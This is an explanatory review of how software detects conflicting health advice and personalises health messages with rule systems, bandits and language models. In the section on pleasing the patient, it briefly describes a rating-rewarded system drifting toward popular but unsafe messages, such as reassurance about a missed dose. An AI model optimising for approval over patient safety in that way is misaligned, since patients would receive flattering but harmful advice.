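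Language models can also find conflicting sources when they look up a factual question. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 81 questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. It paired web documents that gave opposite answers to produce 920 test cases, and used scientific evidence to establish the right answer. GPT-4o was correct in 97.5% of cases when given only the right document and in 64.5% when given only the wrong one, which is lower than the 73.5% it would have scored by always answering "no". With both documents, it scored 94.5% if the right one came first and 81.1% if it came second. Newer models may be harder to mislead.

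Models also tend not to mention that their sources disagree. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), researchers hid two incompatible answers to a question in a long general text. Even when the text had only about 1,000 words, nearly every reply gave one answer and left out the other. The prompt asked for only a name, but models still failed to mention most of the conflicts when the researchers removed that restriction. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that prompts asking for balance help, although models still often give overconfident answers when the evidence clearly conflicts.

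Better evidence can settle whether coffee helps people lose weight, but it cannot settle the aspirin case, because neither statement is false. The right advice there depends on which drugs the patient takes.

### Six types of conflict

*Preclude2*, by Preum, Mondol and colleagues, is a sequel to the conflict detector *Preclude* and describes conflicting advice about grapefruit. The other pairs in the table come from Gatto and colleagues and from the original *Preclude* paper by Preum and colleagues, who collected them from health apps, websites and drug guides.

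| Type | One message | Another message | Why they clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Eat grapefruit, which is nutritious (advice on obesity) | Avoid grapefruit (advice on high blood pressure) | Opposite actions on the same food |
| Conditional | Aspirin lowers the risk of death after a heart attack | Aspirin can cause bleeding problems with warfarin | The reader takes warfarin |
| Temporal | Drink plenty of fluids | Limit liquids before bed | It is nearly bedtime |
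| Subtype | Eat calcium-rich foods such as milk | Use skimmed milk instead of whole milk | The milk is whole milk |
| Quantitative | Up to 400 mg of caffeine a day seems safe for most healthy adults | Have less than 200 mg a day during pregnancy | The limits differ |
| Cumulative | Run for at least 30 minutes a day | Inhale salmeterol, an asthma drug, twice a day | Both raise the heart rate |

A pair can belong to several types. The clash between the caffeine limits, for example, is conditional as well as quantitative.

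Several of these pairs are easy to follow together once the reader knows about both messages. Someone can drink plenty during the day and little before bed, and a pregnant woman who stays under 200 mg of caffeine meets both limits. Readers are at risk if they see only one of the messages, or act on it before the other arrives. Researchers also apply the labels loosely. Gatto and colleagues count advice to limit sweetened snacks as a direct conflict with a statement that fruit can be a healthy snack, although most people could easily follow both. The scores below therefore measure how well programs reproduce the researchers' labels, not how many patients a program would protect.

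### How *Preclude* finds a conflict

Preum and colleagues designed *Preclude* to run on a patient's phone, store each piece of advice, and compare every new message with the earlier ones. It first uses signal words to break a message into an advice tuple. "If" usually introduces a condition, "until" a time, and "because of" an effect.

The program then looks for an object that both messages mention. This takes outside knowledge. A warning about cruciferous vegetables covers kale, for example, but a reader told to eat kale may not know that. *Preclude* uses food lists and MetaMap, a tool that links phrases to medical concepts. The program stores "apple juice" as "apple", "juice" and "apple juice", so that a warning about apples also applies to the juice. It also checks whether the messages are for the same people, since advice that men need 30 to 38 grams of fibre a day does not conflict with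 advice that women need 25.

If the messages share an object and could apply to the same reader, the program determines each one's *polarity*, which is whether it encourages or discourages the object. "Eat" is positive and "avoid" is negative. The researchers collected 18 positive and 21 negative verbs from 380 sample statements, then expanded the lists to 152 and 153 verbs by adding related ones from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning. When a message has no verb from either list, the program uses the polarity of the effect instead. It treats an effect as positive unless the text describes the cause of a disease or of something unhealthy, such as high salt, or contains a phrase like "not safe".

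According to one weight-loss tip, small amounts of alcohol make the body burn more calories. The tip does not tell anyone to drink, so *Preclude* has to determine its polarity from the effect, which is positive. The pregnancy advice "Avoid alcohol if pregnant or trying to conceive" has negative polarity because of the verb "avoid". The polarities are opposite, so the pair is a direct conflict, and the word "if" also makes it conditional.

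*Preclude* has 15 rules for these comparisons:

- Four find direct conflicts by comparing actions with actions, effects with effects, or the action in one message with the effect in the other.
- Nine look for a condition, time or subtype that narrows a direct conflict. If both messages have a condition, the program checks that one person could meet both.
- Two compare amounts when the polarities match, as in "more kale" and "less kale" or 200 mg and 400 mg. They cannot compare different units, such as cups and grams.

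These rules would probably miss the conflict between "Eat more leafy greens" and "Keep your vitamin K intake steady from week to week". Even if a table of nutrients linked leafy greens to vitamin K, the two pieces of advice would not have opposite polarities, because the second neither encourages nor discourages vitamin K.

### What the tests of *Preclude* found

Preum and colleagues gathered 1,156 statements on subjects such as diet, exercise, pregnancy and diabetes. They used 380 to write the rules and kept 776 for testing. On direct conflicts, *Preclude* had an accuracy of 90%, a precision of 0.85, a recall of 0.93 and an F1 score of 0.89. The better of two baselines, a trained classifier originally designed for medical abstracts, had an F1 score of 0.31.

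In a separate breakdown by type, recall for direct conflicts was slightly lower, at 0.90. It was 0.95 for conditional conflicts and 0.94 for subtype conflicts, but only 0.80 for temporal ones. For conflicts about amounts, recall was 0.74 when the messages used words such as "more" and "few" and 0.79 when they used numbers, partly because the program missed some units.

The test was easier than daily use would be. To save work, annotators judged only pairs that shared an object and either had opposite polarities or mentioned amounts. About three-quarters of the 1,294 pairs they judged across both sets of statements were conflicts. Most pairs of messages on a patient's phone are unrelated, so false alarms could easily outnumber real conflicts.

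Many conflicts disappeared when the researchers took information about the reader into account. They counted 49 conflicts between a food-shopping app and a weight-loss app when they included advice for every kind of reader, but 17 for a reader with lactose intolerance, 12 for one with histamine intolerance and 6 for one with gluten intolerance. *Preclude* found 14, 8 and 6 of these, respectively.

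The researchers also tested whether people could spot conflicting advice without a program. They showed ten pairs of statements to 24 adults, 22 of them graduate students in engineering. Participants misjudged 38% of the pairs but reported trouble understanding only 7.5%, so they often did not realise they had made a mistake. They could look things up online, but only six reported doing so. Nine of the ten pairs were conflicts, so someone who called every pair a conflict would have been wrong only 10% of the time. Some answers counted as errors may have been reasonable, since a participant who saw a way to follow both pieces of advice could fairly have said that they did not conflict.

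Patients have a harder task than these students, who saw the two statements side by side. A patient may receive them weeks apart and have to remember the first one.

### Drug guides and daily routines

*Preclude2* extends the rules to drug guides and to what people do during the day. Preum and colleagues started from 34 anonymous prescriptions for patients with several chronic conditions. They collected 1,005 pieces of advice from the guides to 90 drugs and another 1,124 from websites about the patients' diseases. Annotators found 1,024 conflicting pairs:

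- 683 were between two pieces of advice about diseases.
- 313 were between a drug guide and advice about a disease.
- 28 were between two drug guides.

Drug guides seldom conflicted with each other, probably because a doctor had chosen each patient's drugs together, whereas nobody had chosen the web pages as a set. Some conflicting pairs affected several patients, so the total across all prescriptions was 1,595 conflicts, or about 47 per patient. One patient with heart disease, type 2 diabetes and long-term pain had 298.

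*Preclude2* had an overall recall of 0.88. It was weakest on conditional conflicts between a drug guide and advice about a disease, such as the clash between warfarin and leafy greens, where it found only 53%. The researchers attribute the lower scores on drug advice to mistakes about polarity.

Only 163 of the 1,595 conflicts depended on personal details such as age, allergies or smoking, which seems low compared with the shopping app, where conflicts fell from 49 to 6. The number is probably low because the researchers had already limited the comparison to each patient's own drugs and diseases, which are themselves personal information.

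A message can also conflict with a patient's routine. The guide to Synthroid, a thyroid drug, tells patients to take it 30 minutes to an hour before breakfast, so taking it with breakfast breaks the rule. *Preclude2* turns such instructions into a small grammar of times, similar to the one in *ActSafe*, and compares them with a log of meals, sleep and medicine. It found 154 of 172 conflicts between advice and everyday activities, such as driving after taking a drug that causes drowsiness.

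For rules about timing, the researchers combined the prescriptions with two public activity logs. Under one prescription, the person in the Cairo log broke the rule "same time each day" 252 times in 57 days, counting every drug that had the rule. One alert per violation would mean more than four a day from a single kind of rule, which could cause alarm fatigue. The person in the log was not the patient, so these numbers do not show how real patients behave.

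### Training a model to recognise conflicts

Gatto and colleagues trained language models on labelled pairs of statements instead of writing rules. They had 2,006 real pairs and paid online workers to create another 1,897 by altering a real statement so that it conflicted with the original. These added pairs were often medically wrong but useful as examples of language. One training example describes grapefruit as safe with any medication.

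The best model on average was DeBERTa-v3, which is small by today's standards. The table shows F1 scores on real pairs. The contradiction detector is the same model trained only on MNLI, and the last column shows its scores after training on MNLI and then on health advice.

| Type | Random guess | Contradiction detector | Trained on health advice | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
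| Subtype | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Conditional | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Temporal | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The contradiction detector did worse than random guessing on every type of conflict except direct ones. A safety check that relied on such a detector would therefore miss most conflicts that depend on a condition, a time or a subtype.

Subtype conflicts remained hard for the model even after training on health advice, because recognizing them requires facts that the messages do not mention. One example depends on recognizing that goat cheese is a kind of cheese and that the sentence is not about the animal. Extra training on medical research and clinical notes did not help a similar model, perhaps because health advice mostly uses everyday words.

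The better results for conditional and temporal conflicts may come partly from a shortcut. The researchers used a tool to estimate which words influenced the model's decisions. In the conditional conflicts it classified correctly, the model relied on the condition 95% of the time but on the shared topic only 45% of the time. A model that reacts to the word "if" will find many conditional conflicts but also flag harmless advice that contains it. The model tested also missed conditions without such a word, such as the one in "Don't exercise on an empty stomach".

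Gatto and colleagues did not test quantitative or cumulative conflicts. Their scores are not directly comparable with those of *Preclude* because the test pairs were different.

### Using logic to compare guidelines

A newer approach combines a language model with a logic solver, which checks whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) applies it to 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, which doctors prescribe for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. Specialists in each field write their own guidelines, so a patient with several of these conditions is covered by several sets.

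The system first selects recommendations that name both a type of patient and an action, then groups those with similar wording. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, translates each recommendation in three steps. It matches diseases, drugs and tests to standard medical codes, then turns them into conditions that a computer can check, such as "has type 2 diabetes" or "eGFR below 45". (The eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, and lower values are worse.) Finally, it combines these conditions into a rule of the form "if *C*, then *A*", where *C* describes the patients and *A* is the action.

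For two rules with incompatible actions, the solver searches for a possible patient who meets both *C*₁ and *C*₂. If no such patient can exist, the rules do not conflict. Otherwise, it tests whether a patient could meet *C*₁ without *C*₂, and the reverse. The answers determine the type of conflict:

| Type | Patients covered by the two rules | Example | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The same group | With an eGFR under 15 or on dialysis: continue the SGLT2 inhibitor / stop it | 37 |
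| Implication | One group inside the other | With an eGFR under 30: metformin is forbidden / under 45: avoid metformin | 115 |
| Local | Groups that partly overlap | With diabetes and an eGFR of 30 to 45: recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor / with symptoms of low blood pressure: do not use one | 2,442 |

In the last example, the solver could produce a hypothetical patient with diabetes, an eGFR of 40 and dizziness from low blood pressure. Neither guideline is wrong, because the drug would protect this patient's kidneys but could make the low blood pressure worse.

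Xie and Du state in their abstract that 90.6% of the conflicts were local, but their table gives 2,442 out of 2,594, or 94.1%. Either figure probably exaggerates how often the guidelines clash, because a few exceptions can produce many conflicting pairs. Fifty rules that recommend a drug and 49 that forbid it for unrelated reasons would make 2,450 local conflicts. A doctor would probably read a ban for low blood pressure as one exception to all 50 recommendations rather than 50 separate problems. The metformin example is also mild, since a patient who takes no metformin satisfies both rules.

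The language model translated 80.1% of 565 rules correctly, according to a manual check by one of the researchers. Missing context accounted for 63 of the 111 errors. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" might not mention diabetes. If the model copies only the sentence, the rule applies to everyone, and the solver may find conflicts for people the guideline doesn't cover. Other errors included confusing one drug with another and reversing a "less than" sign. The solver cannot detect these errors, because it only works out what follows from the rules it receives.

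Even with these errors left in, the system had an F1 score of 0.861 for detecting conflicts. GPT-5, which compared the recommendations without a solver, scored 0.298. The most informative comparison is with DeepSeek-V3.1, which the system uses for translation and which scored 0.148 on its own. The models working alone flagged too few conflicts. Out of 97 conflicts, GPT-5 found 18 and raised about 6 false flags, while the full system found 87 and raised about 18. The models also did worse when the researchers added up to eight unrelated rules to the text.

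The size of this advantage is uncertain, because Xie and Du built the test set from their own system's output. Clinical experts corrected mistakes in the pairs it produced, but a recommendation that the system had failed to extract could not appear in the test. The test also contained few conflicts of the most common type, which made up 94% of the total. To balance the types, the researchers kept 20 local conflicts, 40 implication conflicts and 37 intrinsic ones, so a score on these 97 pairs is weak evidence of performance on the most common type. The rival models date from 2025, and the much stronger ones released since then may need less help from a solver.

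This method would be easier to apply to patient messages in one respect, because a health app has one user, while a guideline has to cover every possible patient. The app can put that user's diagnoses and test results into *C*₁ and *C*₂, and flag the pair only if both conditions are true or might be. If a blood pressure reading is missing, for instance, the pressure might still be abnormal. Translation would probably be harder, since short messages leave out even more context than guidelines do.

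### Conflicts that the words do not reveal

The advice to run and the advice to inhale salmeterol mention different things, and both are positive. The conflict lies in the patient's heart rate, which neither message mentions. In symbols, let *E*(*a*) be the effect of following message *a*, and let *T* be the highest safe level. A cumulative conflict exists when

*E*(*a*) ≤ *T* and *E*(*b*) ≤ *T*, but *E*(*a* and *b* together) > *T*

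Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a patient's heart rate is 80 beats a minute at rest and should stay below 150. If running adds 60 beats and the inhaler adds 15, each is safe alone, but together they raise the heart rate to 155. Because the result also depends on timing, there may be no problem if the patient uses the inhaler at seven in the morning and runs at five in the afternoon. The effects may not simply add up, because one action can strengthen or weaken the effect of another.

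Preum and colleagues included cumulative conflicts in their definition but did not try to detect them, because that would require data about the patient's body and a model of how each action affects it. Their formal definition also does not quite fit these conflicts, since it requires a shared object. Even when two pieces of advice share an object, the rules can miss a conflict. If two apps each tell a patient to take one tablet of the same drug, the object, action and amount all match, so *Preclude* finds no conflict, and the patient may take a double dose.

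*EyePhy* (Munir, Ahmed and Stankovic, 2015) looks for conflicts by simulating the body with HumMod, a computer model of human physiology with more than 7,800 variables. When an app proposes an action, such as a dose of a drug or half an hour of cycling, *EyePhy* simulates its effects over the next three hours, together with those of earlier actions. The simulation accounts for the dose and the time between actions, which tables of drug interactions usually omit.

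One simulation compared digoxin, a drug for heart failure, with spironolactone, which blocks a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Digoxin raised blood pressure and lowered heart rate, while spironolactone had little effect on either, so these two measurements did not reveal a conflict. But digoxin increased blood flow through the kidneys and spironolactone reduced it.

Two actions with opposite effects on one variable are not necessarily harmful together, and a simulation of the whole body finds such effects almost everywhere. Munir and colleagues counted a variable as affected if, at any minute in the three hours, it differed by more than a chosen percentage from its value in a simulation without the action. With a threshold of 1%, four drugs each affected between 1,098 and 2,588 variables, and cycling affected 3,010. Even with a threshold of 250%, every action affected more than 200.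 The researchers therefore let doctors and caregivers choose which variables matter for a patient, and always include the main vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure.

It is unclear how well the simulator can represent a particular patient. Munir and colleagues write that HumMod accepts a person's age, sex, weight and medical condition. Two years later, Preum and colleagues described it as limited to four drugs, two types of exercise and one healthy 37-year-old man. Stankovic is an author of both papers. With its three-hour window, the system would also miss effects that take several days, such as a new diet changing how warfarin works, but the window can be lengthened.

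A simpler program could tag each message with the vital signs it is likely to raise or lower, then flag any two messages that push the same vital sign in the same direction within a few hours. It would catch the combination of running and salmeterol but not the combination of digoxin and spironolactone. It would also raise many false alarms, because most exercise raises the heart rate and most combinations are safe.

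### How the number of pairs grows

A set of *n* messages contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 different pairs, so 10 messages make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950, and 1,000 make 499,500. The 776 test statements used by Preum and colleagues make 300,700 pairs, not the roughly 602,000 they report. Their figure is 776 squared, which counts every pair twice and also pairs each statement with itself.

False alarms are a bigger problem than computing time. A phone that has already checked 999 messages needs only 999 new comparisons when the next one arrives. But nearly all pairs of messages are harmless. When Gatto and colleagues collected 2,715 new pieces of advice from health websites and looked for pairs with opposite polarities, they found very few useful conflicts. If a program wrongly flags one harmless pair in 1,000, a patient with 100 messages will get about 5 false alarms, and one with 1,000 messages will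 get about 500.

Programs reduce the number of comparisons by skipping pairs that look unrelated. The 2,129 statements for *Preclude2* form about 2.3 million pairs, but only 3,346 remained after the researchers required a shared object, opposite polarities and a link to the same prescription. Xie and Du compare only rules with similar wording. However, requiring a shared object removes cumulative conflicts, such as the one between running and salmeterol, and grouping by wording can stop a program from comparing two rules that describe the same drug in different terms.

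Cumulative conflicts can also involve more than two messages. Three pieces of advice might each raise the heart rate a little, so that any two are safe together but all three are not. A hundred messages contain 161,700 groups of three, so predicting the total effect of everything the patient is likely to do in the next few hours is more practical than testing every group. Dropping expired messages, such as a reminder to take last night's tablet, reduces the checking needed for every type of conflict.

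## Fitting a message to the person and the moment

Two pieces of advice that conflict for one patient may be compatible for another, so software with more information about the patient should be able to choose safer messages. Developers call this personalisation, and it covers three separate choices: whether and when to send a message, what to recommend, and how to phrase it.

### Timing, content and wording

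Many programmes personalise only one or two of these. *Impact of health-promoting text messages on cardiovascular risk* (2026) reports a Swedish trial in which people taking drugs for high blood pressure received four texts a week with lifestyle advice. Smokers got one text a week about tobacco, while non-smokers got an extra one about general heart health. The only personal detail in the wording was the reader's first name at the start. The StayWell programme, which supplied the data for *Personalizing digital mental health*, used a bank of 192 messages with fixed wording, sorted into six categories. For one group of participants, a learning algorithm chose the category and the time of day.

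| Choice | Example of personalisation | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Whether and when to send | Suggest a walk after lunch, when the patient is usually free | The suggestion arrives while the patient's glucose is already low |
| Content | Send tobacco advice only to smokers | A patient on warfarin receives advice to eat more leafy greens |
| Wording | Use the patient's name and a friendlier tone | The new version leaves out a condition or changes an amount |

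Timing and content can both make a correct message dangerous. Wording mostly affects appeal, as long as the action, amount, condition and time stay the same. "Try a short walk if your knee feels better" is safe for someone with a sore knee. "Your knee must be itching for a walk!" is livelier, but it drops the condition, which changes the content.

Personalising messages does not always make them more effective. Suffoletto cites an analysis of text messages about physical activity in which personalised messages had an effect of 0.39 standard deviations and generic ones 0.25, but the difference may be due to chance. In the 16 medication trials he reviews, personalised messages worked no better than generic ones, perhaps because someone who has forgotten a tablet needs only the reminder.

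### Most programmes still use fixed rules

*Systematic review of dynamically tailored eHealth interventions targeting physical activity* (Hietbrink, Lansink and colleagues, 2025) examined 61 programmes for people with chronic diseases, all of which adjusted their support to repeated measurements, such as daily steps. Experts had written the rules for choosing the support in 45 programmes (74%). Eight (13%) used rules learned from data, one combined the two, and the other seven were described too vaguely to classify. The rules also stayed the same throughout in 45 programmes, and changed with the patient's earlier data in nine.

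The programmes used an average of 2.6 kinds of information about each person. Fifty-three used physical activity, 17 used surroundings such as location or weather, and 15 used bodily measurements such as weight or blood pressure. Only three used information about medicines. Without that information, a programme that adapts to the patient's mood and the local weather could still recommend spinach to someone on warfarin.

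Hietbrink and colleagues could not tell whether such programmes work better than ordinary care. Of 24 studies that measured physical activity, nine found a significant advantage over a comparison group, six did not, and nine did not report the comparison. Only two of the 11 studies that measured diet found a significant advantage. The review found little evidence that learned rules improve on those written by experts, although results from some of the more advanced programmes had not yet been published.

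### A bandit that chooses and a language model that writes

A *bandit* is a learning rule that repeatedly picks one of several options, observes the result, and gradually favours the options that do best. A *contextual* bandit also bases its choice on the situation. Bandits need relatively little data, but they usually choose from a short list of fixed messages. A language model can write a new message for every occasion, though how it chooses one approach over another is hard to inspect.

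Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, tested a combination of the two in a 30-day study. Each message encouraged walking by asking people to track their activity, describing the benefits of exercise, describing the harms of inactivity, or comparing them with other people. Each day, participants rated their confidence about exercising and how readily they would join others. They also reported whether they were more concerned with gaining benefits or avoiding losses, and wrote a short account of their day.

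In this micro-randomised trial, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five systems every day. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part actively and rated 941 messages on a scale from 1 (not acceptable) to 5 (liked very much).

| What chose the type of message | What supplied the words | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Fixed template | 181 | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Fixed template | 191 | 2.76 |
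| Language model | Language model | 188 | 3.79 |
| Language model with recent history | Language model | 198 | 3.89 |
| Bandit | Language model | 183 | 3.79 |

Fixed templates scored about one point lower than text from the language model GPT-4 Turbo, after adjustment for message type, the participant's situation and other factors. The three systems that used generated text did about equally well. The combined system's practical advantages are that people can inspect how it chooses a message type and that its shorter prompts cost less.

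The bandit itself seems to have added little. Its choices scored about the same as random ones when both used templates. One possible reason is in the formula that Song and colleagues give for the rating that the bandit expects from message type *a*:

expected rating = *X*ᵀ*β* + *γ*ₐ

Here *X* contains the participant's answers for the day, *β* contains the weight of each answer, and *γ*ₐ is the effect of message type *a*. If a confident mood adds half a point to the expected rating, it adds half a point for all four types, so their order stays the same. The bandit can therefore learn which type people generally prefer, but not which type suits a particular kind of day, which would require a term that combines *X* with *a*. The researchers found no clear combined effects in their later analysis, so leaving out this term may have made little difference.

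The generated messages may also have scored higher because they were longer and more detailed than the short templates, rather than because they were personalised. Song and colleagues accept that the extra length may have suggested personal attention, and recommend that future studies match message lengths. Participants had just written about their day, so a message that mentioned it could seem more attentive even if its advice was no better.

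The ratings also do not show that anyone walked more. Only 28 people completed matching questionnaires about their motivation before and after the study, and their answers showed small, mixed changes. After the study, they felt less guilty about missing exercise but agreed more strongly that exercise was a waste of time, though neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. The second questionnaire also coincided with final exams.

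This appeared to be the closest comparison of fixed and generated health messages available by December 2026. A stronger test would use clinician-approved messages of the same length and measure steps, refills or errors as well as ratings.

In the study, the bandit sets the style of persuasion, but the language model can still set the amount of activity, such as ten minutes of walking or an hour. A safer design would fix the recommended activity and use the model only to generate the encouragement. The prompts also contain no data about other people's activity, so a generated message that "many others" are meeting their goals may be untrue.

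### Deciding whether to send anything

Haag, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave a language model more freedom in *The Last JITAI?* (JITAI stands for just-in-time adaptive intervention), later published at CHI 2025, a conference on human-computer interaction. GPT-4 decided whether to prompt fictional cardiac patients to exercise and wrote the prompts itself. The study used three patients, each in five situations that differed in details such as the time, the weather and the patient's mood.

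GPT-4 responded to each of the 15 situations ten times, in separate chats. Ten health professionals and ten members of the public did the same task, which made 450 responses in total. Each response consisted of a decision on whether to send a message and, if so, a phone notification of up to 75 characters and a longer message. Another 27 members of the public and 11 health professionals then rated the responses without knowing who had produced them.

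On a seven-point scale of appropriateness, the professionals rated GPT-4's responses 5.44 on average, compared with 4.57 for responses by fellow professionals and 4.69 for those by the public. Raters from the public gave similar scores. GPT-4 also scored higher on how engaging, effective and professional its responses seemed.

The raters' comments suggest that GPT-4's advantage came more from its writing than from its timing. Members of the public made 24 negative comments about the timing of GPT-4's responses and 24 about the timing of the health professionals' responses. But only six of the comments on GPT-4 mentioned annoyance or other bad feelings, compared with ten of those on the professionals. Haag and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's friendlier phrasing may explain this. One rater expected to feel "a bit frustrated and groggy" at an early message but thought it would still be motivating.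 Friendly phrasing is fine in a suggestion to take a walk, but it could also make a patient less likely to question a message that is wrong.

Possible harm came up in 3% of the professional raters' feedback on GPT-4 and 11% of their feedback on colleagues, probably about two of 78 comments and eight of 74. GPT-4 suggested a light walk to someone recovering from a cold, and a rater thought rest would be better. One professional's message stressed the risk of a second heart attack, which a rater feared would make an anxious patient feel worse.

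The study shows that GPT-4 could write convincing prompts for patients, but no real patient received one. Clinicians don't normally write phone notifications, so comparing GPT-4 with them may overstate its ability. Haag and colleagues did not compare GPT-4 with the rule-based systems that most programmes use. They collected the responses in June 2023, and current models are much more capable.

### "I twisted my ankle"

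A bandit whose only inputs are the weather, the time and yesterday's steps will keep suggesting walks to someone with an injured ankle. Adding variables for injuries, illnesses and family emergencies would not help much, because the bandit would need many examples of each to learn what to do. Karine and Marlin (2025), in *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy*, propose letting people describe such problems in their own words and having a language model decide whether the bandit's planned message still makes sense. A second paper, *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025), tests their method in more detail.

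The override works like this:

1. The bandit proposes an action from the data it has, for example a message that encourages the person to walk. If it proposes no message, the process ends there.
2. The software puts together a prompt for the language model. This contains a description of the app, the person's latest statement ("I twisted my ankle"), questions to guide the model's reasoning, and data from the last four decisions.
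3. The language model answers whether to send the message. If the answer is no, the software sends nothing. If it is yes, the message goes out unchanged.
4. The software records the person's steps, and the bandit updates its estimates from what the software finally did.

The language model can only block a message, not write or replace one, so the programme's designers keep full control of the content. If it wrongly allows a message, the person gets what the bandit would have sent anyway. The drawback is that someone with a twisted ankle receives nothing, when a suggestion for seated exercises might have been useful.

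Blocking a message is also safe only if the patient can safely go without it. Missing a suggestion to walk does little harm, but a patient who writes "I feel sick and don't want any messages" may still need the reminder to take an essential tablet. For reminders like that, the software should contact a person instead of sending nothing.

Karine and Marlin tested three models on judging 1,000 statements that ChatGPT wrote, half as if from people who felt fine and half as if from people who could not walk. The largest model, Llama 3 70B, was right 99.9% of the time. The smaller Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B were right 92% and 88% of the time, and most of their mistakes blocked messages that could have gone out.

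Real statements are likely to be less clear. In the first paper, the model allowed a message to someone "dealing with anxiety", on the grounds that a suitable message might help. Karine and Marlin count this as an error because their simulated person could not walk, but a human coach might well have made the same choice. Such ambiguous statements affected fewer than 6% of the simulated days.

The rest of the evidence also comes from simulations. When the simulated person was unable to walk on about a quarter of days, the bandit with the override produced a median of 920 extra steps over 50 days, compared with 623 for the bandit alone. When people were rarely unable to walk, the two did about equally well. The simulator was designed so that unsuitable messages make people more likely to abandon the programme, which gives an advantage to any method that blocks them.

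Part of the benefit may have come simply from sending fewer messages. The bandit optimizes only the immediate reward, so it sends too many messages and the simulated person responds less. Blocking any message gives that person a rest. This may be why the most accurate model did not produce the most steps, as Karine and Marlin point out. A comparison with a filter that blocks messages at random would show how much the model's interpretation of the statements contributes.

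### Does knowing the patient make a message safer?

The argument for personalized messages is that a message's safety depends on the patient's current state, which a fixed schedule cannot take into account. On this view, a generic message is riskier because its author had to guess who would read it.

The argument works only if the software has the right information. In the review by Hietbrink and colleagues, all the programmes that adapted to diet relied on patients' reports of what they ate, and people forget meals or leave them out. Software can also mislabel correct data. One of the prompts used by Song and colleagues first describes a list of earlier messages as this user's history, and later as messages "sent to different users". A model that used the second description could ignore the history. If the messages did go to different users, a model that used the first could wrongly credit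 the reader with somebody else's progress.

Information also goes out of date. In Karine and Marlin's method, a person's latest statement counts until they replace it. Their simulated people always report an injury as soon as it happens and report their recovery too. A real patient might mention an injured ankle once and never write again, in which case the app could stay silent for months. Wrongly assuming that a patient is still well is more dangerous, because someone who felt fine on Monday may be too ill to type on Tuesday. Karine and Marlin warn that people may stop responding when something serious happens.

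Giving each statement an expiry date partly solves this problem. After three days, for example, the app could ask "Is your ankle still sore?" before it suggests another walk. For a fact such as a current prescription, the software should check the pharmacy or clinic record instead of relying on a remark the patient made in March. If it cannot get the information, it should send only messages that are safe whether or not the remark is still true.

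### New text that nobody has read

A clinician who spends two minutes on each message can review a bank of 192 messages in about six and a half hours. A language model that writes one message a day for 10,000 patients produces 3.65 million a year, more than any clinic could read before sending them.

Developers can test a sample, but if reviewers find no dangerous message among *n* randomly chosen ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a sample of 1,000 messages, that is 0.3%, or 30 dangerous messages a day among those 10,000 patients. The estimate holds only while the model, the prompt and the patients stay much the same.

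Fixed messages are not safe for everyone either, even when a reviewer has approved them. *Mobile App–Based Intervention and Cardiovascular Risk Factors*, a 2025 trial for people with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes, used a bank of messages that followed Chinese and American diabetes guidelines and took account of Chinese eating habits. This is a sensible way to get accurate messages, but guideline advice can still be wrong for a particular patient, such as advice to eat leafy greens for someone taking warfarin.

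### Pleasing the patient

A system that learns from people's ratings of messages learns which messages they like. Song and colleagues' bandit algorithm used the acceptance rating as its reward. Participants gave higher ratings on days when they were in a better mood, and they rated descriptions of the benefits of exercise higher than warnings about inactivity. A system with this reward would tend to send fewer warnings, whether or not warnings led people to walk more.

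Rewarding a system for highly rated messages does little harm when every message recommends a walk. With medicines, the most popular message could be one telling a patient not to worry about a missed dose. Developers could reward the system for steps or refills instead, but these vary so much for other reasons that the system would learn more slowly. They could also enforce safety separately from the reward, so that a high rating can never make a forbidden message available.

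### The cost in privacy

Fitting a message to the moment requires data about that moment. A daily account of someone's life may mention an illness, an argument at home or a relative's name, and if a company runs the language model on its own servers, it receives all of this. A message that names a drug can also reveal private information if other people see it on a locked phone. Suffoletto advises against labelling people with their condition because it can make them feel stigmatised and less motivated.

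Giving a model more data does not necessarily improve its messages. In Song and colleagues' study, adding up to ten days of history to the prompt raised the adjusted rating by only 0.08 points, which could easily be due to chance. A developer could reasonably leave the history out until a trial shows that it helps.

Another option is to run a small model on the patient's own phone, as Haag and colleagues suggest, so that the text never leaves it. In Karine and Marlin's results, however, the smaller models blocked more messages unnecessarily, which is tolerable for walking suggestions.

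### Approved banks and limited rewriting

Developers can keep some of the benefits of language models without letting them write freely to patients. *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system* describes a service in which language models helped to draft the message templates. Clinicians and telemedicine staff reviewed and revised the templates before the launch and during early use. The service uses fixed rules to determine when to send a reminder about a missing measurement or an appointment, or a notice about an abnormal reading. For weight, it checks changes over one, three and eight days to detect slow rises as well as sudden ones. The developers chose this approach because they considered unrestricted generation too unreliable and hard to control for clinical messages.

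A bank would be safer still if each message had a list of the kinds of patients who should not receive it. For example, "Eat more leafy greens" could be labelled "not with warfarin unless the clinic agrees". For a bank of 192 messages and 50 common drugs or conditions, reviewers would have to make 9,600 judgements, but many of these would be obvious, and the answers can be reused for every patient.

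Limited rewriting would make a bank of approved messages less repetitive. The software would lock the action, amount, condition and time in each message and let the language model change only the greeting, the tone and the reason for acting. "Try a 10-minute walk after lunch if your ankle no longer hurts" could become "You said the office was stressful today, Anna. If your ankle no longer hurts, a 10-minute walk after lunch might clear your head." The new version keeps the walk, its length, its timing and the condition about the ankle. A program can extract these details from both versions and send the original if the details differ, though it may make mistakes.

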